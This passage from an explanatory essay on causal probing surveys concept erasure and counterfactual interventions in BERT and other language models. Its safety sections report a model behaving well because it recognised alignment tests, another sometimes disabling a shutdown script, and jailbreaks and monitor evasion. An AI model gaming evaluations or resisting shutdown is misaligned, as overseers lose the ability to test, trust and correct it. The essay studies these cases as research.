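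The same arithmetic implies that BERT kept, on average, only 33% to 41% of its predictions when the intervention targeted one of the other relations, regardless of the result for the causal relation. BERT may rely on many relations at once, but the interventions probably also damaged other information, since Canby and colleagues later found that this kind of intervention has low selectivity in the last layer.

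Davies and colleagues had a good reason to choose that layer. The blank's hidden state is the only one there that affects the prediction, so the model cannot recover a lost relation from another position. But the model may use a relation in earlier layers to narrow down the candidate words, and rely on it little by the end. The results therefore don't show how the earlier layers use it.

The study also treats all the environmental relations as equally unrelated to the task, which Davies and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Having leaves, for example, is some evidence that something is a plant. A model that uses "has a" to answer an "is a" question may therefore be drawing a sensible inference, but the study gives it a lower score for doing so.

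Earlier studies found that BERT and RoBERTa often change their answers about categories when someone paraphrases the prompt or replaces a singular noun with a plural. Davies and colleagues suggest that partial competence may explain this. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not vary the prompts in their experiment. A direct test would be to check whether the models are more sensitive to rewording on tasks where they have lower competence.

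### Shortcuts, monitors and edits

Knowing which property causes a model's errors is useful even when the errors themselves are visible. Someone who learns that model B relies on the nearby noun's number can add training sentences in which the nouns differ in number. If they had seen only the errors, they might have blamed long sentences or rare verbs and collected the wrong data. A method called SHIFT goes further by removing features that a person judges irrelevant to the task.

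Safety researchers also want to know whether a probe reads the information that the model acts on. Joshi and colleagues, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of a probe that predicts from a hidden state whether a model will refuse a request. The hidden state and the refusal may both depend on something encoded in an earlier layer, such as the presence of alarming words. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, might then change the model's behaviour without changing the probe's reading. A monitor can work without reading a feature that the model uses, as the sleeper-agent detector did. But if the model needs a feature to produce the harmful behaviour, a monitor that reads that feature reliably is harder to evade.

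Knowing which features a model uses matters most for editing it. Changing *n* in model A does not affect its choice of verb, however accurately a probe can read *n*. Even an edit that works at first may fail on other inputs. Joshi and colleagues cite model edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt, and steering vectors that have the wrong strength on new kinds of input. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's hidden states to shift its behaviour in a chosen way. If steering works, the direction gives some control over the behaviour, but it may mix several properties, and changing it may have unintended effects.

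### The pragmatic objection

Some interpretability researchers think the field has put too much weight on understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team gave up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now picks a concrete safety goal and looks for a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for that goal on today's models. It judges methods by how well they do on the proxy task and tries the simplest first.

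The team's main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from the model's hidden states, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years developing, did no better. The researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals.

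In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The DeepMind team did not need access to the model's internals to investigate this. They read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

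The team had also expected probes built from the interpretable features of sparse autoencoders to work better than ordinary probes on new kinds of data, but for the most part they did not. This doesn't refute the robustness argument, because a model doesn't necessarily use a feature just because people can interpret it, but it does show that plausible claims about robustness need testing.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. The DeepMind team accepts that this is a danger. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. To address it, the team would keep testing the proxy and replace it when it fails, while Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state in advance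 which assumptions must hold for a result to carry over to the real goal.

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal statement by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the more ambitious goal. Gao compares fixing a model without understanding it to changing settings in broken software until it works again. The fix may hold, but nobody knows when it will fail. Gao concedes that every existing interpretability technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding devised so far. Richard Ngo, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, objects to choosing research by the benefits expected within a decade, because Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted where their theories would lead.

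The Sonnet example is a stronger argument for asking which features a model uses than the DeepMind team suggests. The good test results were reassuring only if they did not depend on the model recognising the test, and the intervention was a way to check that. The team notes that the direction might also have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, but doubts that this happened. Ruling it out would require knowing how selective the intervention was, that is, what else it changed.

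Causal probing is also a much smaller project than complete reverse-engineering, and it can meet the pragmatic standard. The DeepMind team counts successfully predicting the effect of an intervention as a proxy task. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training AI assistants to make such predictions, in the hope that they will learn how the model works and be able to explain it to people.

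For subject-verb agreement, causal probing has little practical benefit over simpler methods. Anyone who suspects that a model relies on nearby nouns can write sentences in which those nouns differ in number from the subject, then count the errors. Interventions are more valuable when a property is hard to change in the input without changing much else. One example is a model's awareness of being tested. Models can often detect that another language model has written a test, so researchers cannot easily produce a version that passes for real use.

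## What happens to a task when a property is removed?

Perhaps the simplest way to find out whether a model uses a property is to erase the property and see whether performance drops. Researchers call this concept removal. The result is good evidence only if the intervention erases all of the property and nothing else. A model that uses the property may perform as well as before if some of it survives, or may fail for an unrelated reason if other information is erased too.

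### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), mainly as a way to stop classifiers from using attributes such as gender. It starts with an ordinary linear probe, which multiplies each entry of the hidden state *h* by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is above some threshold, the probe predicts "plural". The list of weights, θ, is a direction in the space of hidden states, and only the part of *h* that lies along θ affects the prediction. INLP subtracts that part:

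h′ = h − (θ·h / ‖θ‖²) θ

Here θ·h is the probe's weighted sum and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The weighted sum of h′ is always zero, so the probe now gives the same answer for every sentence. The vectors for which the sum is zero make up the probe's nullspace, and the subtraction projects h onto it.

One projection is rarely enough to remove a property, because a new probe can often predict it from other directions. INLP trains a second probe on the altered hidden states, removes its direction too, and repeats until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. If the property has 12 possible values, the probe has 12 directions, and each round removes all of them.

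Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on word vectors, using the words most biased towards one gender. Before the intervention, a linear classifier could tell male-biased words from female-biased ones with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still got 85.0%. The vectors still contained gender information in a form that linear classifiers couldn't detect. This matters for causal probing because the later layers of a Transformer are also nonlinear, so they may still be able to use the information.

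### Choosing better directions

INLP removes the direction that best predicts the property, which is not always the best one to remove. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, instead treat removal as a game between two players:

min over θ, max over P of Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, θ·Phᵢ)

The first player chooses probe weights θ to minimize the prediction error ℓ, given the labels yᵢ. The second chooses a projection P, which removes a fixed number of directions from every hidden state hᵢ, to maximize that error. After a good projection, even the best linear probe does badly. For linear regression, Ravfogel and colleagues found an exact solution and proved that INLP can remove more directions than necessary.

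They found no exact solution for classification. The problem is hard because an average of two projections is usually not a projection, so the second player can't move smoothly from one option to another. Their method, RLACE, allows the averages as well and improves each player's choice a little in turn. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) extends the same game to some nonlinear encodings.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed a simpler method, mean projection, in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. It averages the hidden states for each value of the property and removes the direction between the averages, without training a probe. On the gender task, one projection kept linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and changed the similarities between other words less.

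Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a constant guess does at least as well as any linear predictor of a property if and only if the average hidden state is the same for every value of that property. A linear predictor's average output for plural subjects depends only on their average hidden state, so if singular subjects have the same average hidden state, their average output is the same too. Under the usual measures of error, which are convex, varying the output around that average can't reduce the error.

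Many interventions equalise the averages. LEACE is the one that changes the hidden states least, in mean squared distance, among all linear maps with an added constant:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

LEACE applies the formula from right to left. It subtracts the average hidden state μ from *h*, then applies W, which rescales the space so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P keeps only the part that correlates with the property, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and LEACE subtracts the result from the original *h*. LEACE needs no training loop because the formula uses only averages and correlations.

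Belrose and colleagues give a small example. Let *x* and *z* be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let the hidden state be (*x*, *x* + *z*). An ordinary projection would erase *z* by setting the second entry to zero, which moves the state by a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE sets the second entry to *x*, keeping the part that is unrelated to *z*, and moves the state by a mean squared distance of only 1.

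The guarantee that no linear classifier can detect the property is narrower than it sounds. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still help rank inputs by the property even if its average is the same for every value of the property. In the toy hidden state (*s*, *n*), *s* is the subject's number and *n* is the nearby noun's. Suppose the two match in nine sentences out of ten, and singular and plural are equally common. To erase *n*, LEACE replaces the state with (*s* − 0.8*n*, 0). The first entry now averages zero for both values of *n*, as guaranteed, but it still has the same sign as *s*, so guessing *n* from that sign is right 90% of the time.

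The guarantee also applies only to the data as a whole, not to each group within it. LEACE could erase gender from a collection of biographies but leave it recoverable from those of nurses. A nonlinear classifier may also still find the property. Belrose and colleagues suspect that hiding a property from every nonlinear classifier, without damaging other information, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

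### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to study which properties BERT relies on to predict words. They chose six: each word's grammatical relation (such as subject or object), its part of speech in a fine and a coarse classification, the type of name it belonged to, if any, and whether it began or ended a phrase. They erased each property from the last layer's hidden states and measured how often BERT's top prediction was the actual word. In the first experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before any erasure was about 94%.

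They added two controls. The first removed the same number of random directions, because removing any directions might hurt performance. The second gave the model back the correct value of the erased property and retrained the final step. If performance recovered, losing the property could explain the drop.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
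|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could predict the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, yet erasing this property did not hurt the model's performance. Grammatical relations had the lowest probe accuracy, but erasing them had the largest effect. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was only 0.085. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and Elazar and colleagues warn against comparing the sizes of the effects, because INLP removed far more directions for some properties than for others. The phrase-start result is better evidence that high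 probe accuracy doesn't imply importance, because the property is decodable but the last step of the model doesn't seem to need it.

The result for grammatical relations is weak. BERT's hidden states have 768 entries, and INLP removed 738 directions, although some of these may overlap. Removing random directions did almost as much damage. In a second experiment, BERT's accuracy at filling in masked words fell from 57.0% to 4.7% after either kind of removal, so this experiment cannot show whether BERT uses grammatical relations.

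The evidence for part of speech is much better. When Elazar and colleagues erased the coarse version in the second experiment, accuracy fell to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% for random directions. A loss of general information might have increased errors everywhere, but accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners, such as "the", and only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. BERT also chose more words of the wrong category, replacing "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the intervention and 3,982 times after it.

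The second control, which adds back the correct coarse part of speech, is harder to interpret. It raised word accuracy in the first experiment to 97.3%, which is higher than before the removal. The labels evidently gave the model extra help, so the recovery doesn't prove that INLP removed only part of speech. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the restored property may make up for other losses.

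### When later layers recover the property

Elazar and colleagues also erased properties from earlier layers and trained new probes on the layers that followed. When the input words were not masked, erasing the coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers lowered the accuracy of later probes by only 6 to 13 percentage points, presumably because the later layers recomputed it from the remaining information, such as the identity of the word. Erasing it from the upper layers lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points.

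Because a model can rebuild a property after it is removed, a negative result is ambiguous. If we erase a property at layer 3 and the output stays the same, the model may not use the property, or it may have rebuilt it by layer 6. In the experiment with hidden words, the property did not come back after it was removed from the second layer, and probes on later layers never got above about 42%. So whether a property can come back depends on the input as well as on the layer.

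Erasing phrase boundaries from the last layer of the model with hidden words had little effect, but erasing them from some middle layers lowered its accuracy. BERT may use phrase boundaries only in its earlier layers.

Belrose and colleagues tried to prevent recovery by applying LEACE at every layer. They fitted it to the first layer, passed the altered states to the second, fitted it again there, and so on. Fitting LEACE to every layer of the unaltered model would not work, because each intervention changes the hidden states that reach the next layer.

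Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from seven language models and measured the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. For LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. SAL, an earlier method that ignores correlations between features, raised the loss to 3.24. Both methods remove everything a linear probe could use, so the difference must come from other damage. Belrose and colleagues conclude that SAL would have led them to overestimate the importance of part of speech.

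LEACE may also overestimate how much a model relies on a property. After LEACE removed part-of-speech information, Pythia 6.9B had a loss of 3.57 bits per byte, compared with 2.66 for a baseline that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could still have used those frequencies to do at least as well as the baseline. The intervention therefore seems to have disrupted more than part of speech, at least in this model.

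### Repeating the experiment with better tools

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the amnesic probing experiment for three of the six properties. INLP removed 779, 765 and 240 directions in their runs, while mean projection and LEACE removed 41, 45 and 12, one for each value of the property. The table gives BERT's word accuracy after each method, with the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in brackets. BERT's input included the words it had to predict, and its accuracy without any intervention was 94.1%.

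| Property | INLP (%) | Mean projection (%) | LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. One of these was fine part of speech, for which Elazar and colleagues had reported a large effect. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not reproduce that effect with INLP, which needed more rounds in their runs. With the other two methods, targeted removal always did more damage than random removal.

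BERT seems to use these properties, but much less than the first experiment suggested. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by about 85 points in that experiment, but by only 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. It is hard to say which estimate is closest to the truth, because mean projection and LEACE left the properties about equally hard for a probe to predict, yet mean projection lowered accuracy about twice as much. The results also come from single runs on one model.

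The random control is also easier to pass when an intervention removes few directions. Removing 41 random directions out of 768 hardly affects BERT, so almost any 41 directions that BERT relies on will look important by comparison. A stricter control would remove directions that encode a different property.

The erasure method also affects the layer at which a property seems to matter most. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6, but LEACE did the most at layer 11. INLP removed 360 independent dimensions, and LEACE removed 17.

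### Grammatical number in BERT

Lasri and colleagues applied INLP to subject-verb agreement in BERT. They fitted separate interventions to nouns and verbs, and applied them at the position of either the subject or the missing verb.

Erasing grammatical number at the subject's position harmed BERT's subject-verb agreement up to layer 8, but not in later layers. Erasing it at the verb's position did harm only from about layer 9 onwards. This is probably because information about number moves from the subject's position to the verb's around those layers. In the last layers, a probe could still read the number almost perfectly from the subject's position, but agreement no longer depended on it there.

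Lasri and colleagues then blocked attention to see how the information travelled. Accuracy fell by only about 10% when they stopped the verb's position from attending to the subject, even across many layers, but by up to 40% when they stopped every word from attending to it. Much of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words in the sentence.

They also swapped the interventions. Directions that encode number in verbs had little effect when removed from nouns, and vice versa. This shows that BERT encodes number differently in the two. The swap is also close to the stricter control described above, since it removes directions that carry real information about number elsewhere in the model. It does little harm, so general damage is unlikely to explain the original effect.

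Another explanation is possible at the verb's position, where the hidden state may encode the number of both the subject and any nearby noun. These numbers usually match, so a probe trained to detect one could easily pick up the other.

### Probes that pick up correlated properties

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) argues that this problem undermines concept removal in general. Model A shows how it arises. Its hidden state is (*s*, *n*) and its margin is 2*s*, so it ignores the nearby noun. Suppose a researcher who doesn't know this wants to test whether A uses *n*, and trains a probe on sentences whose nouns always match. On those sentences *s* and *n* are equal, so any direction with positive weights on both entries predicts *n* perfectly. Say the probe learns (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1.

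For "The boy with the keys", the hidden state is (−1, 1) and the probe's weighted sum is −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2. Removing the direction means subtracting −0.2 × (0.8, 0.6), which gives (−0.84, 1.12). A's margin goes from −2 to −1.68, so A still produces "locks". For "The boy with the key", the state is (−1, −1) and the sum is −1.4. Removing the direction gives (0.12, −0.16), the margin becomes +0.24, and A switches to "lock".

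The intervention changed the verb by altering *s*, but the researcher would conclude that A uses the nearby noun's number. A probe for the subject's number could have found the same direction, because the two properties have identical labels on the training sentences. If the researcher had meant to erase *s* and tested only sentences like "The boy with the keys", they would have seen almost no effect and might have concluded that A hardly uses the one property it relies on.

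Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can still go wrong when the training data include sentences in which the nouns differ, so that only *n* predicts *n* perfectly. They consider a probe that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Suppose it begins by using only the right feature. If a correlated feature also predicts the right label for the few examples nearest the boundary, tilting the boundary towards that feature moves it further away from them. The probe will therefore use both features, although this does not make it more accurate.

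Even a perfect probe wouldn't solve the problem for INLP. Suppose the nouns match in nine sentences out of ten and the first probe finds *n* alone. INLP removes *n* exactly, leaving (*s*, 0). But *s* still predicts *n* 90% of the time, so the second probe finds *s*, and INLP removes that too. A can then do no better than chance, even though it never used *n*.

LEACE does less damage here, but it still changes A's margin. After it replaces the state with (*s* − 0.8*n*, 0), the margin shrinks from −2 to −0.4 on "The boy with the key" and grows to −3.6 on "The boy with the keys". The verb never changes, but an experimenter who measured the margin would wrongly infer that A uses *n*. This follows from the guarantee, because as long as *s* correlates with *n*, removing all correlation with *n* requires altering *s*.

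Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in trained classifiers. In one task, a classifier based on RoBERTa judged whether one sentence contradicted another, and the property to remove was the presence of words like "nobody" and "never". They trained the classifier only on examples with the same value of this property, so that it wouldn't learn to use it. Erasing the property should then have made no difference. But whenever the property correlated with the right answer in the data used for removal, INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. On two tasks with tweets, where the properties were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

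Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the unwanted property was sentence length. After seven rounds of INLP, when accuracy began to fall, changing the length altered the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%. INLP had made the classifier depend on sentence length, which it had not used before.

The controls from amnesic probing may not detect this kind of error. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction would barely overlap with *s*, so removing it would not harm A, and the effect of removing the probe's direction would look genuine. Restoring the correct value of *n* wouldn't reveal the error either, because a retrained final layer could predict the verb from *n* and be right 90% of the time.

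Canby and colleagues make two replies to such criticisms. One is that earlier work had shown these limits only when the aim was to stop a model from being fine-tuned to use a property, whereas causal probing tests whether an existing model already uses it. This reply doesn't really fit Kumar and colleagues' main experiments, in which they kept the classifier fixed while applying INLP. However, they had trained those classifiers for particular tasks, and did not test a pre-trained model on ordinary word prediction.

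The other reply is that the evidence concerned only linear concept removal, while researchers can also use nonlinear interventions or switch a property to another value instead of erasing it. Those methods are worth testing separately. However, the mistake about model A came from correlated training data, and a researcher who switched *n* by moving the hidden state along (0.8, 0.6) would also change *s*. Breaking the correlation in the data is a more direct remedy. In the contradiction task, INLP reduced the classifier to chance at every nonzero level of correlation, although in the artificial task it eventually did so even at zero correlation.

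## What happens when a property is switched to another value?

A researcher can switch a property to another value instead of erasing it, for example by making a singular subject plural. This is called a counterfactual intervention, and it allows a more specific prediction than erasure does. If model A loses the subject's number, its margin becomes zero and it has to guess, getting about half its verbs right. Many kinds of damage could have the same effect. But if *s* goes from −1 to +1, A's margin goes from −2 to +2 and it should choose the wrong verb every time. Damage to unrelated information is much less likely to make a model consistently wrong.

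Switching a property also has a counterpart in ordinary language. Canby and colleagues point out that making the subject of "The boy with the keys" plural corresponds to replacing "boy" with "boys", but no English noun corresponds to "boy" with its number erased. The closest is perhaps a noun like "sheep", which has the same form in the singular and the plural.

### Moving the state across the boundary

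Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, introduced AlterRep, a method that reuses the linear probes from INLP. Each probe has a direction *w*, of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and a boundary between the property's two values. INLP removes the hidden state's component along every direction, which leaves a state *h*_N that lies on all the boundaries. AlterRep then adds the components back on whichever side the researcher wants:

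h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |w·h| w

h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |w·h| w

The sum runs over all the directions, and |w·h| is the distance between the original state and that probe's boundary. Every probe classifies h⁺ as positive and h⁻ as negative, whatever the original value was.

The setting α controls the strength of the intervention. When α is 1, a component on the wrong side of the boundary moves to its mirror image across it, and one already on the right side stays where it is. Larger values push both further from the boundary. Ravfogel and colleagues used 4 and found similar trends at other values, but at 8 errors also rose somewhat on control sentences that the intervention should not have affected, perhaps because the hidden states had become too unlike ordinary ones.

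AlterRep moves each state by a multiple of its original distance from the boundary, so it can move some states much further than others. For example, a probe could learn the direction (0.8, 0.6) from sentences whose nouns always match in number. To make the subject plural with α = 4, AlterRep moves "The boy with the key" from (−1, −1) to (4.6, 3.2), and model A switches to "lock". But it moves "The boy with the keys" only from (−1, 1) to (−0.2, 1.6). The probe now classifies the subject as plural, but *s* is still negative, so A still produces "locks".

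### Inside or outside a relative clause

Ravfogel and colleagues used AlterRep to test whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses to choose verbs. In "The skater that the officers love [is/are] happy", the missing verb is outside the relative clause "that the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". If BERT uses the boundary, marking the verb's position as inside the clause should make BERT choose a verb that agrees with "officers" more often, and marking it as outside should make this error rarer. Neither change should matter when the two nouns have the same number.

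The probes used to find the directions were trained to distinguish words inside a relative clause from words outside one. The training sentences had nearly the same words, such as "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", so that "book" appeared with both labels. All the verbs were in the past tense, which rarely shows grammatical number in English, so the probes were less likely to detect number instead.

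The probability of error is the wrong verb's share of the combined probability of "is" and "are". For sentences whose nouns differed in number, it was 8% before the intervention. Marking the verb as inside the relative clause raised the probability of error by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7. Marking the verb as outside the clause lowered it by at most 2 points, at layer 6, which was within the margin of error. The probability of error did not change significantly in sentences whose nouns matched in number or in sentences without relative clauses.

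The interventions on BERT had the expected effect only in layers 5 to 8, although a probe could detect relative clauses with over 90% accuracy in every layer after the initial word embeddings. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, but less well, so BERT seems to encode the types partly in the same way.

General damage to the model could have produced some of this pattern. A model that no longer represented which noun was the subject would still choose the right verb form when both nouns take the same one, so its errors would rise only when the nouns differ in number. But intervening along random directions did not produce the predicted changes. Among sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, marking the verb as outside the clause also lowered the probability of error by up to 16 percentage points. This second result is weaker evidence than it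 looks, because sentences selected for their errors have more room to improve than to get worse.

The experiment is good evidence that BERT uses clause boundaries, but the effect is modest. Even after the strongest intervention, BERT assigned most of the probability to the correct verb. This may be because AlterRep changed only part of the encoding, or because BERT had already largely determined the verb's number by layer 7.

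### Switching the subject's number

A similar intervention on number had a much larger effect. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) reversed each hidden state's components along eight number directions found with INLP, at a strength equivalent to α = 4. They reasoned that accuracy near 0% would show that they had switched number, while accuracy near 50% would show only that they had erased it.

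Before Hao and Linzen intervened, BERT chose the right verb in 91.7% of sentences. After they reversed grammatical number at every position in layer 8, it chose the wrong verb in 84.6%. The intervention also reversed the other noun's number, so this result alone does not show that the subject's number was responsible. When they intervened only at the subject's position in that layer, accuracy fell to 57.5%.

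The average combines two kinds of sentence with very different results. In "The author that the teachers admire [is/are] happy", only "author" shows that the subject is singular. Changing the representation at the subject's position in any layer up to the sixth reduced accuracy on such sentences to almost zero. In "The author that admires the teachers [is/are] happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the subject is singular, and the same change had no effect. Someone who tested only the subject's position in the second kind of sentence might have concluded that BERT ignores the subject's number.

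In layers 10 to 12, directions learned at the subject's position had no effect anywhere. When Hao and Linzen learned new directions from the main verb's position and intervened there, accuracy at layer 12 fell to 7.6%. This fits Lasri and colleagues' finding that number information moves to the verb's position in the later layers.

Hao and Linzen also tested for side effects by applying the intervention to words other than nouns and verbs. BERT's perplexity on these words, a measure of how badly it predicts them, did not rise, whereas reversing components along eight random directions increased it by a factor of 53. The unchanged perplexity is only limited evidence against side effects, because the intervention moves a hidden state in proportion to its components along the number directions, and words without grammatical number may have very small ones. The test also doesn't show whether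 changing the subject's number at the verb's position would affect the encoding of a nearby noun's number.

They conclude that a linear encoding of number fully determines BERT's choice of verb. That seems close to right for their sentences, which all follow a similar template, but they acknowledge that other factors may matter in more natural text.

### Following a probe's gradient

AlterRep works only with linear probes. A gradient-based intervention works with any differentiable probe, meaning one for which we can calculate how a small change to each entry of the hidden state would affect the probe's error. Together, these effects form the gradient. The researcher trains a probe, chooses a new value for the property, and then, keeping the probe fixed, changes the hidden state in the direction that makes the probe more likely to predict that value.

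Davies and colleagues took their version from adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image so that a classifier mislabels it. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

h′ = h − ε · sign(∇L(h, z′))

Here L(h, z′) is the probe's error when the new value z′ is treated as the correct answer, and ∇L is its gradient. The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive, negative or zero, so every entry of h with a nonzero gradient moves by ε. Davies and colleagues print a plus sign before ε, as in the original attack, which aims to increase the error on the true answer. Reducing the error on a new answer requires a minus sign, as in the targeted attack described in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016).

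Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

h_{t+1} = Π(h_t − η · sign(∇L(h_t, z′)))

The step size is η, and Π moves any entry that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit. Davies and colleagues used 40 steps of ε/10. With a linear probe for a property with two values, the signs of the gradient never change, so PGD reaches the same state as FGSM after ten steps and stays there. Recalculating the gradient makes a difference only if the probe is nonlinear.

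The bound matters because the probe's error is a poor guide to when to stop. If a linear probe outputs a probability, moving further in the right direction always reduces its error, even when the probability of the new value is already close to 1, and the extra movement can damage other information. Davies and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 because even random changes did considerable damage at 0.3, while smaller values changed very few predictions. The bound applies to each entry separately, so the whole state can move further than ε. If all 768 entries of a BERT hidden state move by 0.1, the state moves a Euclidean distance of about 2.8.

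### One step in the toy models

Suppose a researcher wants to make the subject of "The boy with the keys" plural, again using the probe direction (0.8, 0.6). Both weights are positive, so FGSM with ε = 1.5 raises both entries by 1.5, and the hidden state goes from (−1, 1) to (0.5, 2.5). Model A's margin rises from −2 to +1, so A switches from "locks" to "lock". The researcher correctly concludes that A uses the subject's number, but FGSM changed *n* as much as *s*.

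The side effect matters more in model B. Its margin rises by 3.75, from 0.5 to 4.25, but switching *s* from −1 to +1 and leaving *n* alone would have raised it by only 2. The rest of the increase comes from the noun, which the researcher did not mean to change. The researcher would therefore think that B relies on the subject's number almost twice as much as it does.

A better probe might not solve this. FGSM ignores the size of the weights, so a probe with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 would produce the same state. With those weights, a step proportional to the gradient would barely move *n*.

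A small bound can also be misleading. With ε = 0.2, the state becomes (−0.8, 1.2). The probe already classifies the subject as plural, but A still produces "locks" and will until ε exceeds 1. A researcher who stopped as soon as the probe's output changed would wrongly conclude that A does not use the subject's number.

### Changing how BERT reads an ambiguous sentence

In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) used a probe's gradients to change BERT's encoding of a sentence's structure. They set no limit on how far a hidden state could move, and continued until the probe's error had not improved for 5,000 steps. Davies and colleagues warn that this can do indiscriminate damage. As a partial safeguard, Tucker and colleagues used ambiguous sentences and switched only between structures that the words allowed.

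In "The woman saw the boy and the dog [was/were] falling", "was" fits if the woman saw the boy and only the dog was falling. "Were" fits if she saw that both were falling. If BERT uses the sentence's structure to choose the verb, switching its representation of that structure to the second reading should make plural verbs more probable.

Tucker and colleagues described each reading with a parse tree, a diagram of how the words in a sentence combine. Their distance probes predicted how many steps separate two words in the tree, and their depth probes predicted how far down each word is. Both kinds did well on ordinary sentences. Switching the reading with a three-layer distance probe had the expected effect at layers 4 to 21, where the plural reading gave plural verbs a higher probability than the singular reading did. Switching it with the depth probe had no consistent effect.

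They repeated the test on sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet ... ran". A noun or pronoun such as "she" fits the gap if the dog scratched the vet, and an adverb such as "immediately" fits if the vet is the one who ran. Again, the distance probes shifted BERT's predictions towards words that fitted the chosen reading. General damage to the model could lower its accuracy, but would be unlikely to favour adverbs under one reading and nouns under the other.

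None of the probes had a consistent effect on a version of BERT trained to answer questions. Tucker and colleagues suggested that this model might not use syntax, but said they could not prove it. An intervention may change a probe's output without changing the features the model uses.

### When the model and the probe use different copies

A follow-up paper, *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022), found evidence that this had happened. It considers a hidden state that contains two copies of the same information. A probe may learn to read one copy while the model uses the other. A gradient-based intervention then changes only the probe's copy, so the output stays the same even though the model uses the property.

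BERT seems to store syntactic information redundantly. When its 768-entry hidden states were split in half, one half contained an estimated 2.2 nats of information about a word's depth in the parse tree, and the other contained 2.6. The whole state contained only 2.7, so most of the information was available from either half.

To solve this, they hid a random selection of the hidden state's entries from the probe at each training step. This technique, known as dropout, forces the probe to learn from every entry that helps. With dropout, depth probes also had a clear effect on BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs. On a question-answering BERT, smaller than the one in the 2021 study, ordinary probes had small or inconsistent effects, while dropout probes had much larger effects in the expected direction. The dropout probes were worse at predicting syntax, so better accuracy doesn't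 explain their larger effects.

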